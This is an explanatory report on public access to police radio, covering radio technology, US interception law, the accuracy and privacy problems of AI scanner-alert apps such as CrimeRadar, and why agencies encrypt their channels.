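# AI Monitoring of Police Radio and Other Public Data: Privacy, Access and Accountability

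## What makes police radio public?

Police dispatchers use two-way radio to send officers to calls, and officers use it to report what they find. In much of the United States, anyone with a suitable receiver can listen, and people have done so for about a century. Listeners have included hobbyists, reporters, users of streaming sites and, recently, users of AI alert apps, which turn the audio into written incident reports. Some agencies have encrypted their channels. How public their radio traffic was before encryption depends on how the systems were engineered, on two federal statutes, and on how many people listened.

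### From dispatcher to officer

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which advises American public safety agencies on communications, lists the parts of a typical system in its primer for officials, *Funding and Sustaining Land Mobile Radio (LMR) Trio Part 1* (2023): handheld radios, more powerful radios in vehicles, fixed base stations at the dispatch centre, a network joining them, and repeaters. Outsiders can hear so much because of the repeaters. A handheld radio is weak, so a repeater on high ground receives its signal on one frequency and, as the RadioReference Wiki's *Trunking Basics* explains, simultaneously resends it on another. Every police radio in the area tunes to that second frequency. A scanner, which is a receiver that steps through a list of frequencies and stops when it finds traffic, can also tune to it without the agency's cooperation or knowledge.

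In a conventional system, each group of users has its own frequency. The scanner manufacturer Uniden gives the example of a police force on 460.500 MHz and a fire department on 154.445 MHz. A listener can tune to one frequency and hear whole conversations. Most radio systems worked this way until the late 1980s, when frequencies began to run short and agencies moved to trunked systems, in which a computer shares a pool of frequencies among all users.

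Training notes from Berks County, Pennsylvania, describe how such a system handles a call. Idle radios all monitor a control channel, which carries only data. When an officer presses the talk button, the radio sends a request that includes its talkgroup, a virtual channel for people who need to speak to one another. The computer picks a free frequency and announces it on the control channel. Every radio set to that talkgroup switches to that frequency, a tone sounds, and the officer speaks. The setup takes about half a second. When the conversation ends, the frequency goes back into the pool, and the next exchange may use a different one.

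Twenty frequencies can carry hundreds of talkgroups in this way. Fort Worth's police had six channels before trunking. Afterwards, according to Uniden, the North Side alone had 11, and teams such as SWAT and narcotics had their own. This division matters for public access because it lets an agency treat the dispatch channel, which carries calls for service, differently from the tactical channels used for raids and surveillance.

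An ordinary scanner tuned to one frequency of a trunked radio system picks up fragments of unrelated conversations. Uniden claims in an owner's manual that monitoring such systems was impossible before it invented a scanner that decodes the control channel and follows a chosen talkgroup from frequency to frequency. Location still limits what such a scanner can receive. Iowa's statewide system transmits a talkgroup's audio only from towers where some radio is using that talkgroup, according to *Radio Registration, Affiliation, and Scanning* (2024), a paper from ISICSB, the board that runs the system. An ambulance crew that drives out of one tower's range can lose the county fire talkgroup until a fire engine arrives near the next tower. A hobbyist's scanner at home has the same limitation, so covering a whole state requires receivers in many places.

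### What encryption changes

Police radio can be digital without being encrypted. A digital system converts speech into bits, and any scanner built for the format can convert them back. Encryption adds a step in which an algorithm scrambles the bits using a key, a long random number. Only a radio with the same key can unscramble them. CISA's *The Who, What, When, Where, How, and Why of Encryption in P25* (2024), a guide to the digital standard that many American agencies use, notes that anyone may still intercept the encrypted signal. Without the key, a listener hears only silence or garble.

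The guide recommends 256-bit keys, which have too many possible values to guess (roughly a 1 followed by 77 zeros), whereas computers can search the 56-bit keys of an older standard in hours. Technicians load keys by plugging a device into the radio or sending them over the air, and should change the keys whenever a radio goes missing. Encryption is set separately for each talkgroup, so an agency can encrypt the narcotics team's talkgroup and leave dispatch open, or encrypt everything.

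### A century of listeners

The first police broadcasts were public because the government required them to be. Detroit's police commissioner, William Rutledge, began experimenting with car radio in 1921. *The Dragnet* (Cohen, 2013) recounts that federal regulators eventually licensed his station on condition that the public could receive it and that it carried entertainment. "We first must play a tune on the fiddle," Rutledge complained, and the station played "Yankee Doodle" before sending officers their calls. In Chicago, police bulletins interrupted the programmes of a commercial station, WGN, and crowds of listeners sometimes reached the scene before the police. From 1929, New York's police put their messages into code.

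Police then moved to short wave, partly because the public could listen in on the old channels, according to Radio Doings, a magazine of the period. The public began listening to short wave too. In 1933 the chief of police in Indianapolis showed Congress a short-wave set from the car of criminals who had murdered one of his officers. The Heinl Radio Business Letter (1933), a trade newsletter, reported that he proposed a federal restriction and that the proposal's sponsor admitted it had no chance that session. Two complaints that agencies make today, about crowds at the scene and criminals listening in, are therefore about ninety years old.

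Gizmodo's *A Brief History of Listening In on Police Radios* describes how people outside the police have used these broadcasts. The photographer Weegee leased a police radio and drove around New York at night looking for pictures. Mass-market scanners arrived in the early 1970s, and users at first had to buy a separate crystal for each frequency. The Black Panthers used scanners to find arrests in progress. In Long Beach in 1976, as many as 25 radio enthusiasts trailed a $7,000 ransom pickup, and police suspected that all the cars with antennas had scared off the kidnappers.

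Trunking in the 1980s and digital voice in the 2000s each shut many listeners out for a while. Both times, manufacturers developed scanners that could receive the new signals, though digital scanners at first cost about $700, up from $100–200 for earlier models. Encryption is different because no manufacturer can sell a scanner that decodes encrypted radio without the key.

The internet enlarged the audience for police radio. Lindsay Blanton started RadioReference, an online directory of frequencies, in 1998 and later founded Broadcastify, a streaming platform. Much of Broadcastify's audio comes from volunteers, called feed providers, who receive local radio traffic and upload it, so one person near a tower can now serve listeners anywhere. By June 2020 the platform carried some 7,000 feeds, including aircraft, rail and marine traffic, and departments supplied about 15 percent of the public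 safety feeds. During one weekend of that year's protests over the killing of George Floyd, 275,000 people tuned in.

Phones play these streams rather than picking up police signals directly, but the streams still affected police. HeraldNet's *More police departments look to keep public from listening in* reported that Washington's police chief, Cathy Lanier, defended her department's encryption in 2011 by pointing out that listeners once had to sit beside a stationary scanner but could now follow officers from anywhere.

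People who streamed police radio still had to sit through long silences and decipher jargon and codes. The app Citizen did that work for them. Around the start of 2018, KQED reported that the company hired trained staff to monitor dispatch calls, translate them into plain English and pin each to a map. Citizen claimed about 250,000 users in New York and San Francisco, who could get an alert for anything within a quarter of a mile. Each alert required a trained person's time, and AI has since reduced that need.

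### The law on hearing and repeating

The federal Wiretap Act makes intentionally intercepting other people's communications a crime punishable by up to five years in prison (U.S. Code, *Interception and disclosure of wire, oral, or electronic communications prohibited*, 2023). One of the Act's exceptions, which Congress added in 1986, lets anyone intercept radio from a governmental, law enforcement or public safety system, "including police and fire, readily accessible to the general public."

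That last phrase has a technical meaning. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* for the same chapter treat a radio communication as readily accessible unless it falls into one of five categories:

- scrambled or encrypted transmissions;
- transmissions using a modulation technique whose essential details someone has withheld from the public to keep the communication private;
- signals riding on a subcarrier of another transmission;
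- traffic on a common carrier's system, such as a telephone company's, apart from simple tone pagers;
- traffic on certain listed frequencies, with an exception for some two-way voice.

The list does not mention price, skill or audience size. A talkgroup that requires a $700 scanner and has no listeners is as "readily accessible" as one with thousands. An encrypted channel, however, falls outside the exception. The chapter defines interception as acquiring the *contents* of a communication, so a person whose scanner picks up only garble has probably broken no law, but a person who defeats the encryption is not protected by the exception.

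Whether people may repeat what they hear is a harder question. A section of the Communications Act of 1934, titled *Unauthorized publication or use of communications* in the U.S. Code, forbids intercepting a radio message and divulging it without the sender's authority, or using it for one's own benefit without being entitled to it. A wilful violation can bring a $2,000 fine and six months in prison. The maximum rises to $50,000 and two years for a first conviction if the violation was for commercial gain, so a company that sells alerts risks a heavier penalty than a hobbyist who posts one. But the section begins "Except as authorized by chapter 119, title 18," which is the Wiretap Act. This exception leaves open whether permission to hear police radio includes permission to repeat it.

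Tulsa gave selected media businesses access to its police patrol traffic but not its tactical traffic. Larry Gass modified radios so that newsrooms could hear both, and a jury convicted him under the Communications Act. In *United States v. Gass* (1996), a judge of the US District Court for the Northern District of Oklahoma acquitted him. The judge read the opening words of the section Gass was convicted under as limiting the whole section, as three federal appeals courts had done. He found it absurd that Congress would let people intercept police radio under one statute only to expose them to prosecution under another. The Wiretap Act bars disclosure of *unlawfully* intercepted messages, and intercepting Tulsa's traffic was lawful if it was readily accessible. The jury should have decided whether it was, but the question was never put to them.

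Media lawyers have been more cautious. In RTDNA's *Use of Information From Police Scanners*, a guide for broadcast journalists, Kathleen Kirby and Ari Meltzer point out that the exception mentions interception but not publication. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) held the same view for decades. Its old fact sheet, which FindLaw reprinted as *Interception and Divulgence of Radio Communications*, said that a tow-truck operator could lawfully listen to a report of an accident on a police channel but could not profit from it by sending a truck to win the business. In 2011, after a Supreme Court ruling on the constitutional protection of publishers, the FCC dropped its statement that divulging police transmissions is illegal and called the law unsettled.

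The *Gass* reasoning is weakest on the word "authorized," because the Wiretap Act does not forbid repeating lawfully intercepted police radio, which is less than authorizing it. The decision is also a single trial court's view and binds no other court. Still, the risk of prosecution looks small in practice. Kirby and Meltzer knew of no broadcaster whom the government had prosecuted for divulging police or fire traffic. *Interception of Radio Communications*, an archived Department of Justice manual for prosecutors, says that many petty violations of the section do not merit a federal case.

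States also restrict where people may keep a receiver and what they may do with it. In New York, equipping a car with a radio that can receive police frequencies is a misdemeanor without a local permit, punishable by up to six months in jail, a $1,000 fine, or both, though licensed radio amateurs are exempt (FindLaw, *Equipping motor vehicles with radio receiving sets*). Florida's rule also covers business premises (Florida Senate, *Unlawful to install or transport radio equipment*, 2023). A separate Florida provision punishes people who intercept police radio to help commit a crime or escape arrest (Counsel Stack, *Unlawful use of police communications*, 2026). The car rules date from when people listened on dashboard receivers. The wording of New York's statute does not seem to cover the way most people now listen, because a phone playing an internet stream does not receive police frequencies.

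These protections keep listeners from being punished, but they don't oblige an agency to keep its radio audible. Kirby and Meltzer state that no law requires public feeds, and the judge in *Gass* observed that a government that wants its signals protected need only take them out of the "readily accessible" definition.

### Four meanings of "public"

Suppose a dispatcher sends a patrol car to a named address at two in the morning because a neighbour has heard shouting. The call is *receivable* if the talkgroup is unencrypted and a tower near a listener carries it. It is *lawful to hear* under the Wiretap Act's exception, though a New Yorker who hears it on an unlicensed car receiver may be committing an offence. Whether it is *lawful to republish* depends on an unresolved dispute over the Communications Act. It is *actually known* only to people who were listening at the time and remember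 the address. For most of the past century, that meant a few hobbyists and perhaps a night editor.

People who say that police radio "was always public" are usually right about the first two meanings and wrong about the last. The call was technically public data, information that anyone may lawfully obtain, whether or not many people do. The household at that address also had practical obscurity, the protection people have when public information about them is scattered, hard to find or soon forgotten. Aggregation erodes that protection by combining separate pieces of information that reveal more together than each does alone. A searchable list of every call to the address in three years reveals much more about the household than one call does.

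Presentation also affects how people interpret police calls. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues in *Community Surveillance Apps* that scanner listeners often know they are hearing unverified reports, but the same call shown as a red dot near someone's home looks like a confirmed threat.

Under the federal definition, whether a call is "readily accessible" does not depend on how many people receive it. A call that three people overheard has the same status as one that appeared on a hundred thousand phones. The clearest way for an agency to change that status is to encrypt the channel.

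## How does AI turn radio traffic into public alerts, and what goes wrong?

In 2018, a trained employee listened to dispatch calls and wrote alerts for the Citizen app. Software now writes the first version for several apps. One of the most popular is CrimeRadar, which had more than 2 million users by the end of 2025, according to The Shib Daily's *AI Crime App CrimeRadar Sparks Panic With False Alerts, Company Issues Apology* (2025), a second-hand account of an investigation by BBC Verify, the BBC's fact-checking team. Its App Store listing, TownTalk Labs' *CrimeRadar by TownTalk*, advertises a map, alerts and the original audio behind each entry. Citizen and the local news app NewsBreak have also used AI to write alerts.

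### From an antenna to a phone

Volunteers called feed providers supply the audio. Their computers run a program such as trunk-recorder, which saves each conversation on a trunked system as a short file labeled with its talkgroup. One person can record several systems. In iceman977th's thread *CrimeRadar* on RadioReference's forum, a provider with the username IcomIcR20 wrote that his equipment covered three radio systems and five sites.

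Broadcastify accepts this audio either as a feed, which is a continuous stream like a radio station, or as separate short recordings through its Calls service. The recordings suit software much better because each one already has a talkgroup label and no silence. In December, KD0FEO, a volunteer provider in Minnesota, reported in the same thread that he had uploaded 2,042,212 recordings since 26 July 2025, or about 14,000 a day.

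Companies' software can then request the recordings automatically through the Calls API. A provider called xicarusx wrote that CrimeRadar and NewsBreak were using both the API and the feeds, and making "big money" from audio that volunteers supplied for free. In his replies, Broadcastify's founder, Lindsay Blanton, disputed the complaint about money but not the claim that the companies had access, and he described working with both.

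From here on, the app company's software does the work:

1. A speech recognition model converts the recording into text.
2. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, turns the text into a headline and a short summary.
3. The software looks up any address in the text to find its coordinates.
4. The app puts a pin on the map and may send a notification to phones nearby.

CrimeRadar removes entries from view after two weeks, according to *Local police chiefs weigh in on pitfalls, benefits of AI scanner apps* (Hoffman, 2026).

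### What listening costs

Suppose a company pays someone $20 an hour to listen to one channel. A year has 8,760 hours, so round-the-clock coverage costs $175,200 in wages. In 2023, OpenAI began selling access to Whisper, its speech recognition model, for $0.006 a minute, or 36 cents an hour. At that price, transcribing a year of continuous audio costs about $3,150, less than 2 percent of the wages.

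For all of Broadcastify's roughly 7,000 feeds, one listener each would cost about $1.2 billion a year, and transcription would cost about $22 million.

Real costs differ for both listeners and software, because a person can follow several quiet channels at once and software doesn't need to transcribe silence. The company also pays for summaries, maps and notifications. But a listener paid $20 an hour would have to follow more than fifty channels at once to match the software's price. This price difference explains why Citizen now has competitors that offer coverage of every state. In 2019, Citizen covered five cities using a mix of people and technology, according to Claims Journal (2019).

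### How accurately machines transcribe police radio

Researchers usually measure speech recognition by its word error rate, which is the number of words a program gets wrong, leaves out or invents, divided by the number of words spoken. On clean recordings of people reading aloud, one version of Whisper has an error rate of 2.7 percent.

Police radio is far harder to transcribe. *Speech Recognition for Analysis of Police Radio Communication* (Srivastava, Chou and colleagues, 2024) compared several models' output with human transcripts of 46 hours of Chicago police audio, about 62,000 transmissions. Those hours came from about 80,000 that the researchers downloaded from Broadcastify. *Pretrained ASR Pseudo-labeling for Noisy Police Audio* (Chaparala, Huang and colleagues, 2026) and *Conducting Reliable Keyword Estimation with Unreliable ASR in Police Audio Data* (Molloy, Miller and colleagues,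 2026) tested Whisper and a more recent model, Qwen3-ASR, on recordings from Baltimore and Chicago.

| Study | City | Who or what transcribed | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues | Chicago | Off-the-shelf models | 47.5–50.8% |
| Srivastava and colleagues | Chicago | A model with extra training on local recordings | 27.3% |
| Srivastava and colleagues | Chicago | People, compared with one another | 25.9–28.9% (medians) |
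| Chaparala and colleagues | Chicago | Off-the-shelf models | 34.4–43.5% |
| Chaparala and colleagues | Baltimore | Off-the-shelf models | 36.1–36.9% |
| Molloy and colleagues | Baltimore | Off-the-shelf models | 48.2–67.5% |

Most of the gap between the two Baltimore results seems to come from how the researchers treated numbers. Police constantly use numeric codes, and a model may write the same code as "ten four", "10-4" or "104". Chaparala and colleagues converted these to one format before counting errors. Without that step, their two models' error rates in Baltimore rise to 60 and 67 percent, almost exactly what Molloy and colleagues found for the same models. The lower figures better reflect how much meaning a transcript loses, but they still mean roughly one error for every three words.

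Some of those errors are harmless, such as "a" for "the", but others replace the message with unrelated words. Chaparala and colleagues give examples in which the number "935" became "nice to meet you" and the call sign "charlie 22" became "are they playing too". Models also add words that nobody said. In one of the Chicago tests, the newer version of Whisper added about one such word for every seven spoken.

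People struggle with this audio too. The Chicago transcribers marked about 13 percent of transmissions as at least partly unintelligible. The off-the-shelf models could not mark unclear speech, so they could only guess or leave a gap. The comparison with people is also imperfect, because the transcribers heard long stretches of conversation while the models received one transmission at a time. Machines do better under laboratory conditions. *Conducting Mission-Critical Voice Experiments with Automated Speech Recognition and Crowdsourcing* (2025) describes a recogniser that can approximate human listeners on emulated public safety radio.

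An app could avoid some mistakes by withholding transcripts that its model is unsure about. But Chaparala and colleagues found that the models' confidence scores were a poor guide to which transcripts were wrong. A standard confidence threshold discarded less than two of about 24 hours of recordings and barely changed the error rate in three of four tests. Asking a language model to reject implausible transcripts worked better, but the Baltimore transcripts that passed still had an error rate of about a third.

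Extra training on local audio brought the Chicago model close to human performance, but the benefit may not carry over to other cities. When the Baltimore group trained Whisper on Baltimore transcripts, its results in Chicago got worse, and training it on Chicago transcripts improved its results in Baltimore only slightly. An app that covers the whole country may therefore need human-made transcripts from many places.

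The errors also affect the words that matter most. In Baltimore, Whisper systematically missed "10", "4" and "9", parts of common police codes, and "adam", which stands for A. Molloy and colleagues show that researchers counting words across a large collection can partly correct for this by having people transcribe a sample, measuring how far off the machine's counts are, and adjusting the total. With the correction, they could make statistically valid estimates for 56 percent of police keywords, up from 43 percent with machine transcripts alone. The method corrects averages, so an app can't use it to check whether a particular alert is wrong.

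None of these papers tested CrimeRadar's own system, which may be better or worse than the models they used. A word error rate also doesn't translate directly into a rate of false alerts, because one mistake can make a summary false while several small ones may not change its meaning.

### How a routine call becomes an emergency

On 10 April 2026, CrimeRadar falsely reported a shooting at an elementary school in Mount Vernon, Missouri. The company said its system had transcribed "show me out at" as "shooting at", according to Audacy's *AI system erroneously sends school shooter message, terrifying parents and kids*. Officers use the first phrase to tell a dispatcher where they have stopped. School officials had already started following their plans for a real shooting.

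The mistake in Bend, Oregon, in December 2025 was similar. According to The Shib Daily's account of the BBC's findings, an officer at a charity event accidentally set off an alarm that signals an officer is down. At the event, called "Shop with a Cop", officers take children to buy toys. CrimeRadar's software transcribed the name as "shot with the cop", which seemed to confirm the alarm. Tangermann's *AI Is Mangling Police Radio Chatter, Posting It Online as Ridiculous Misinformation* reports that Sheila Miller, a police spokeswoman, told reporters such an alert is especially frightening for officers' families. Hoffman found that the recording was murky but a person could make out the right words.

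On 27 April 2026, the police chief in Orange, Massachusetts, radioed for a car to check whether a particular person was at the town hall. An AI summary turned that person's name into "shooter at Town Hall". Someone posted the summary on social media, and police in the next town called to ask about an active shooter.

In each case the wrong phrase was ordinary for police radio, so a filter that looks for implausible transcripts would probably miss all three.

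The language model can add errors of its own. In Boulder, Colorado, dispatchers use "fire rider" for a firefighter who travels in an ambulance to help care for a patient. CrimeRadar misunderstood the term and reported that a firefighter had gone to hospital after a medical emergency and that the firefighter's condition "was not disclosed", according to Firehouse's *AI-Powered Alert Apps Issue Inaccurate Incident Notifications in CO*. That last detail makes the mistake look like careful journalism. Bend police complained that another dispatch app, which they did not name, added words such as "chaotic" and "urgent" to ordinary calls. In one case, described in KTVZ's *Close call turns into fight in Bend restaurant parking lot*, the app reported that a car had crashed into a restaurant when the driver had hit a bench and a table outside.

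Software can also combine unrelated calls. In July 2026, officers in Waco, Texas, held a training exercise on a secondary channel. A police spokeswoman said that an app, which she did not name, had merged this traffic with the main channel's and reported an officer injured in a shooting, according to KXXV's *Waco police warn residents about AI-generated crime alerts* (2026).

Training exercises can cause false alerts even when the software transcribes every word correctly, because crews talk as if the emergency were real. On 30 January 2026, residents of Frederick, Colorado, received an alert about a downtown commercial fire that firefighters were only simulating. Someone commented online that he was sitting in the building and nothing was happening. The fire district could not confirm which app had sent the alert, though Firehouse found a CrimeRadar post describing a fire in downtown Frederick.

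AI alerts can also get locations wrong. On 9 December 2025, CrimeRadar falsely told users that a 17-year-old had been shot in downtown Columbia, Missouri, at 7:13 a.m. KMIZ's *Columbia Police Department warns of AI dangers following false shooting report* (2025) reported that, according to police, the app had transcribed dispatches from other jurisdictions. The alert cited Randolph, Jackson and Perry counties, none of which covers Columbia, and a "Genevieve County", which does not exist in Missouri, according to KBIA's *AI crime app spreads false report of downtown shooting*. In Longmont, Colorado, the app reported an apartment fire, but the recording it linked to contained no location.

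Finally, even a perfect transcript can contain false information. Dispatchers pass on what callers tell them before anyone has reached the scene, and the first caller may be mistaken. People who listen to scanners have always faced this problem.

### False alerts that did not come from radio

False alerts can come from sources other than scanner audio, including official data. In Boulder, a Nextdoor alert about an active shooter at a federal facility came from an old online post that AI had picked up, police told Firehouse. NewsBreak published a story about a New Jersey shooting on Christmas Eve 2023 that police called "entirely false", and took four days to remove it. Its AI tool rewrote material from the web, according to *Top news app caught sharing fake AI news based on AI summaries* (2024). PulsePoint, an app that takes its information directly from dispatch centres, twice reported a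 fire at a Costco in Bend within 24 hours because of technical faults, KTVZ reported.

In December 2026, residents of Delmont, Pennsylvania, received alerts about robberies, assaults and gunfire through Life360, a location-sharing app. The borough's police called the alerts fictitious and said it was unclear how or why the app was producing them, according to WPXI's *Delmont residents report getting fake crime alerts in Life360 app, police say* (2026). The alerts may or may not have been based on radio traffic.

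### CrimeRadar's safeguards

A December 2025 BBC Verify investigation found false or misleading CrimeRadar alerts in Ohio, Colorado, Missouri, Oregon, Tennessee and Texas, according to Ground News' *Minnesota man accuses AI crime app of defamation*. The article also reports a dispute over an alert that allegedly labelled a call to assist an officer as a sex crime. The company behind CrimeRadar acknowledged "serious transcription issues" and apologised. It said it had improved its audio processing and would let agencies and residents submit corrections.

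By August 2026 the company was telling Hoffman that it checked posts in several ways. Its software verifies addresses, and a second set of AI systems screens posts. People review particularly sensitive incidents, such as those involving children. The software automatically removes a post that gets enough negative feedback from users, and staff correct or remove a post when an agency reports a discrepancy. The company also said it had strengthened its checks on incidents involving schools and firearms after the Mount Vernon alert.

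The feedback system only works after people have seen the alert. In Mount Vernon it stopped further distribution, but the school had already responded. In Orange it had no effect because nobody sent the company feedback. The company also said that the Orange report, which was of a shooter at a town hall, had not met its "escalation criteria for high-stakes incidents", which suggests a serious gap in those criteria.

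Removing a post doesn't correct it either. Dionne Waugh, a Boulder police spokeswoman, pointed out that when a post disappears, people are left unsure whether anything happened. Screenshots keep circulating, and they may not include CrimeRadar's disclaimer, which appears when a user opens an alert for details.

Even a very accurate system needs checks before publication, because most of its alerts can still be false. Suppose an app processes 10,000 transmissions a day from one region and mistakes one in every 1,000 for a report of a shooting. It avoids this mistake 99.9 percent of the time but still produces ten false alarms a day. If two real shootings also occur that day and the app catches both, ten of its twelve shooting alerts are false.

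The error rate and the number of shootings here are invented, but the volume is realistic. KD0FEO's uploads alone exceeded it, and the Baltimore collection contains 91 million recordings from 40 months, or about 75,000 a day.

Having a person check the audio behind those twelve alerts would probably be fairly cheap. At two minutes per alert, the job would take 24 minutes a day. The company would keep nearly all the savings from automation, because nobody would have to listen to the other 9,988 transmissions. However, the review would delay the alerts that users most want quickly by a few minutes. The company would also have to pick the right alerts for review, and the Orange report was missed at that step.

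Citizen appears to have chosen speed over human review. 404 Media's *Citizen Is Using AI to Generate Crime Alerts With No Human Review* cites three sources who said the company's AI was sending alerts before any person had reviewed them. Employees added context or removed private information after users had received the notification. In one case the software turned "motor vehicle accident" into "murder vehicle accident".

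### When the alert is accurate

Citizen's AI alerts also exposed people's names and licence plates. These details may well have been correct, which would make the exposure worse. Companies can try to eliminate invented names, but better speech recognition makes real ones easier to publish.

An alert from Greenfield, Massachusetts, shows how a largely accurate report can affect the privacy of the person it describes. On the evening of 30 July 2026, a man in a convenience store allegedly put on a ski mask, showed a bread knife and damaged property. The police chief told Hoffman that CrimeRadar's summary matched the incident, although it gave the time as 6:32 p.m. instead of 9:32, perhaps because the software used California time. Police treated the episode as a mental health incident and took the man to hospital. People nearby had good reason to want the alert that evening. Once he is gone,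 they soon have little use for it, but he still has an interest in privacy.

Many entries have no such safety value. In iceman977th's thread, Enforcer52, a feed provider in Texas, listed some that CrimeRadar had produced from his feeds. They included alerts about a woman with liver disease who needed help, a woman having seizures at a named trailer park, and a man whose hand had swollen after a cat bit him. Enforcer52 complained that the alerts were trivial, but the larger problem for the patients might be that a neighbour could work out who they were.

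Accurate alerts can also endanger police operations. IcomIcR20 wrote that he had seen a NewsBreak alert, taken from a tactical channel, about a surveillance operation still in progress. If his account is right, better transcription would only have made the alert more useful to the person under surveillance.

The harms therefore need different remedies. Better models and human review reduce false alarms. Protecting patients and operations requires leaving out some correct information, which a system meant only to summarise radio traffic faithfully isn't designed to do.

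Besides frightening people, false alerts can add to dispatchers' work. In Boulder, worried residents made a series of calls to dispatchers after the false Nextdoor alert. Cindy Hunter, who supervises dispatchers in Greenfield, told Hoffman that calls to check an app's reports can tie up staff who should be handling emergencies. Such calls also come from people following the apps' advice to verify alerts with official sources.

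### The feed providers' protest

By December 2025, some of the volunteers who supplied the audio were objecting in forum posts to what companies did with it. The posts don't show how widely other providers agreed. Blanton described the critics as a small group.

Some objected to the quality of the alerts. Enforcer52 wrote that the errors and trivia made it look as if feed providers were responsible for them. KD0FEO, who also ran a public safety page, said he had to answer for events that never happened. After CrimeRadar mistook a fire training exercise in his county for a real emergency, he received messages for almost two hours. Others resented companies profiting from volunteers' work, and several warned that the alerts would lead agencies to encrypt their radio traffic.

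The most specific complaint concerned tactical channels. Broadcastify's rules for ordinary feeds, as iceman977th quoted them, already limited providers to routine dispatch and special events and barred tactical, SWAT, narcotics and detective traffic. But IcomIcR20 wrote that Blanton had asked contributors to the newer Calls service to upload every talkgroup. He said he saw no problem at first, because only people who supplied recordings from a system could hear its police tactical talkgroups. Broadcastify then opened them to paying subscribers, and AI companies began to use them.

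On this account, the volunteers had agreed to share sensitive audio under certain conditions, and the platform later changed its audience. IcomIcR20 responded by blocking tactical talkgroups on his own equipment. KD0FEO had tried the same thing, but found that a neighbouring provider's receivers still picked up the channels and uploaded them, so one volunteer's block did not make them any less available.

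xicarusx urged others to stop supplying Broadcastify altogether and to send their audio to OpenMHZ, a platform that he said did not sell access. He also argued that Broadcastify could run a better alert service itself. He said he had built one for a few areas, with a speech model trained on local radio and volunteers who confirmed each alert before it went out. iceman977th threatened to keep his feeds running but silent, with a message explaining the protest.

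Blanton replied that he would end any feed that did this. He wrote that participation was voluntary and that anyone who no longer benefited was free to leave. But he conceded that the use of tactical channels "should not have happened" and said that fixing it was a priority.

According to posts in Enforcer52's thread *CrimeRadar has apologized for the distress caused by false crime alerts*, Blanton announced soon afterwards that CrimeRadar had removed sensitive talkgroups. IcomIcR20 said he had been told that the removal covered the database's "Law Tac" and "Law Talk" categories nationwide. He said he had seen no alerts from either category since, and that CrimeRadar had been receptive to his suggestions.

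KD0FEO asked whether the block also covered fire departments' tactical channels, where the exercise in his county had taken place. Blanton replied later in the thread but did not answer him. The false fire alert in Frederick, also from a training exercise, came the following month.

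## Why were police agencies already encrypting their radios?

American police had been closing radio channels for more than a decade before AI alert apps spread in 2025, so an agency that encrypts today may have reasons unrelated to AI. Before then, agencies were replacing old radio systems and responding to an FBI data security policy and a notice from the California Department of Justice. They also cited officer safety, victims' privacy and the phone apps that let anyone listen.

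### How many agencies had encrypted

There is no national count of police agencies that encrypt their dispatch channels, but the available evidence suggests that few did in 2011 and many did by 2025.

In 2011, the security researcher Matt Blaze told HeraldNet that relatively few local departments used encryption. He expected many of those that did to give it up, because sharing keys with every officer and neighbouring agency is difficult. Five years later, *Now hear this* (Collins, 2016) described concealing dispatch traffic as a trend that some departments were resisting.

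The closest thing to a national figure comes from CISA's *SAFECOM Nationwide Survey* (2024), which was open to every American public safety organisation in 2023. Of the local organisations that used two-way radio, 36 percent had no voice encryption, so about 64 percent had some. An organisation that encrypted only its narcotics channel counts the same as one that encrypted everything. The survey also combines police with fire departments, ambulance services and dispatch centres, and 62 percent of the local organisations served 25,000 people or fewer. It therefore can't show how many Americans had lost access to their local police dispatch.

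Hobbyists maintain a state-by-state list, RadioReference Wiki's *Encrypted Agencies*, which leaves out agencies that encrypt only sensitive channels. This is the right measure, but it depends on volunteers to notice and report each change. In *Radio Encryption*, the Fremont Police Department says it understands that most California agencies now encrypt their primary channels, but acknowledges that no precise count is available.

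### New radio systems made encryption easy

An agency that wants to encrypt an old radio system may have to replace or modify every radio that uses it. If the agency is already replacing the system, encryption can require little more than changing a setting.

Utah spent five years replacing a radio system dating from the 2002 Winter Olympics with one built to the P25 digital standard. The new system allowed encryption, and the Utah Communications Authority let each agency choose whether to use it. Its director said far more agencies were encrypting their channels than leaving them open, according to KSL's *Many Utah law enforcement agencies are choosing to encrypt their radio channels*. The sheriffs of Washington and Weber counties encrypted theirs within a month of each other, and Salt Lake City's police planned to follow, but the Davis County sheriff declined.

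Many other agencies have had the same opportunity. In CISA's survey, about a third of local organisations said their main radio system was no more than five years old. Another 42 percent said theirs was more than ten years old, so more replacements are probably coming. About four in five shared a system with other organisations, which means one decision can lead many agencies to encrypt. In Alameda County, California, a regional radio authority led the county's police agencies to encryption in October 2025.

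Sharing also makes encryption riskier, because a responder without the right key can't hear the others. In 2015, Washington, D.C., turned off encryption for its fire department after firefighters had radio trouble in a smoke-filled subway tunnel where one person died. The transit agency blamed changes to the fire department's radios, including encryption, but the city denied that encryption was the cause, according to Claims Journal's *Agencies Turn off Emergency Response Radio Encryption* (2016). The police chief in Naugatuck, Connecticut, encrypted only tactical channels and kept his main dispatch channel open, partly so that his officers could talk to other agencies. These cases partly support Blaze's prediction, but Utah's experience suggests that the broader trend was the opposite.

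Several European countries encrypted police radio much earlier, some twenty years before AI alert apps existed. Britain, the Netherlands and Finland built national emergency networks around the early 2000s using TETRA, a European digital radio standard, and encrypted police traffic from the start. Listening to police radio without permission was already an offence in Britain, so encryption enforced an existing ban, whereas in the United States it ended access that federal law allowed. A national government could decide once for every police force, while thousands of American agencies decided separately as their equipment wore out.

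### What the FBI policy requires

When American agencies explain why they encrypt, they often cite the FBI's rules for criminal justice information (CJI), which is data from the FBI's law enforcement databases.

Suppose an officer stops a car and radios the driver's name to a dispatcher, who searches the National Crime Information Center (NCIC), an FBI database, and finds a warrant. That result is criminal justice information (CJI). In the edition of its security policy that California cited in 2020, the FBI (2020) required agencies to encrypt CJI with a key of at least 128 bits whenever they send it outside a physically secure location. The policy covers land mobile radio, the kind police use, so the dispatcher may not read out the warrant on an unencrypted channel.

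The dispatcher can instead switch to an encrypted talkgroup, send the result to the computer in the patrol car, or telephone the officer. The FBI's *Criminal Justice Information Services (CJIS) Security Policy* (2024) still exempts voice calls on mobile phones from its encryption requirement. It also states that the policy aims to protect CJI until an agency makes an authorised release, for example "in the interest of public safety." That might cover a warning about a dangerous fugitive.

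The FBI raised the minimum encryption key length for criminal justice information in transit to 256 bits in June 2026, according to the California Department of Justice's *Information Bulletin* (2026).

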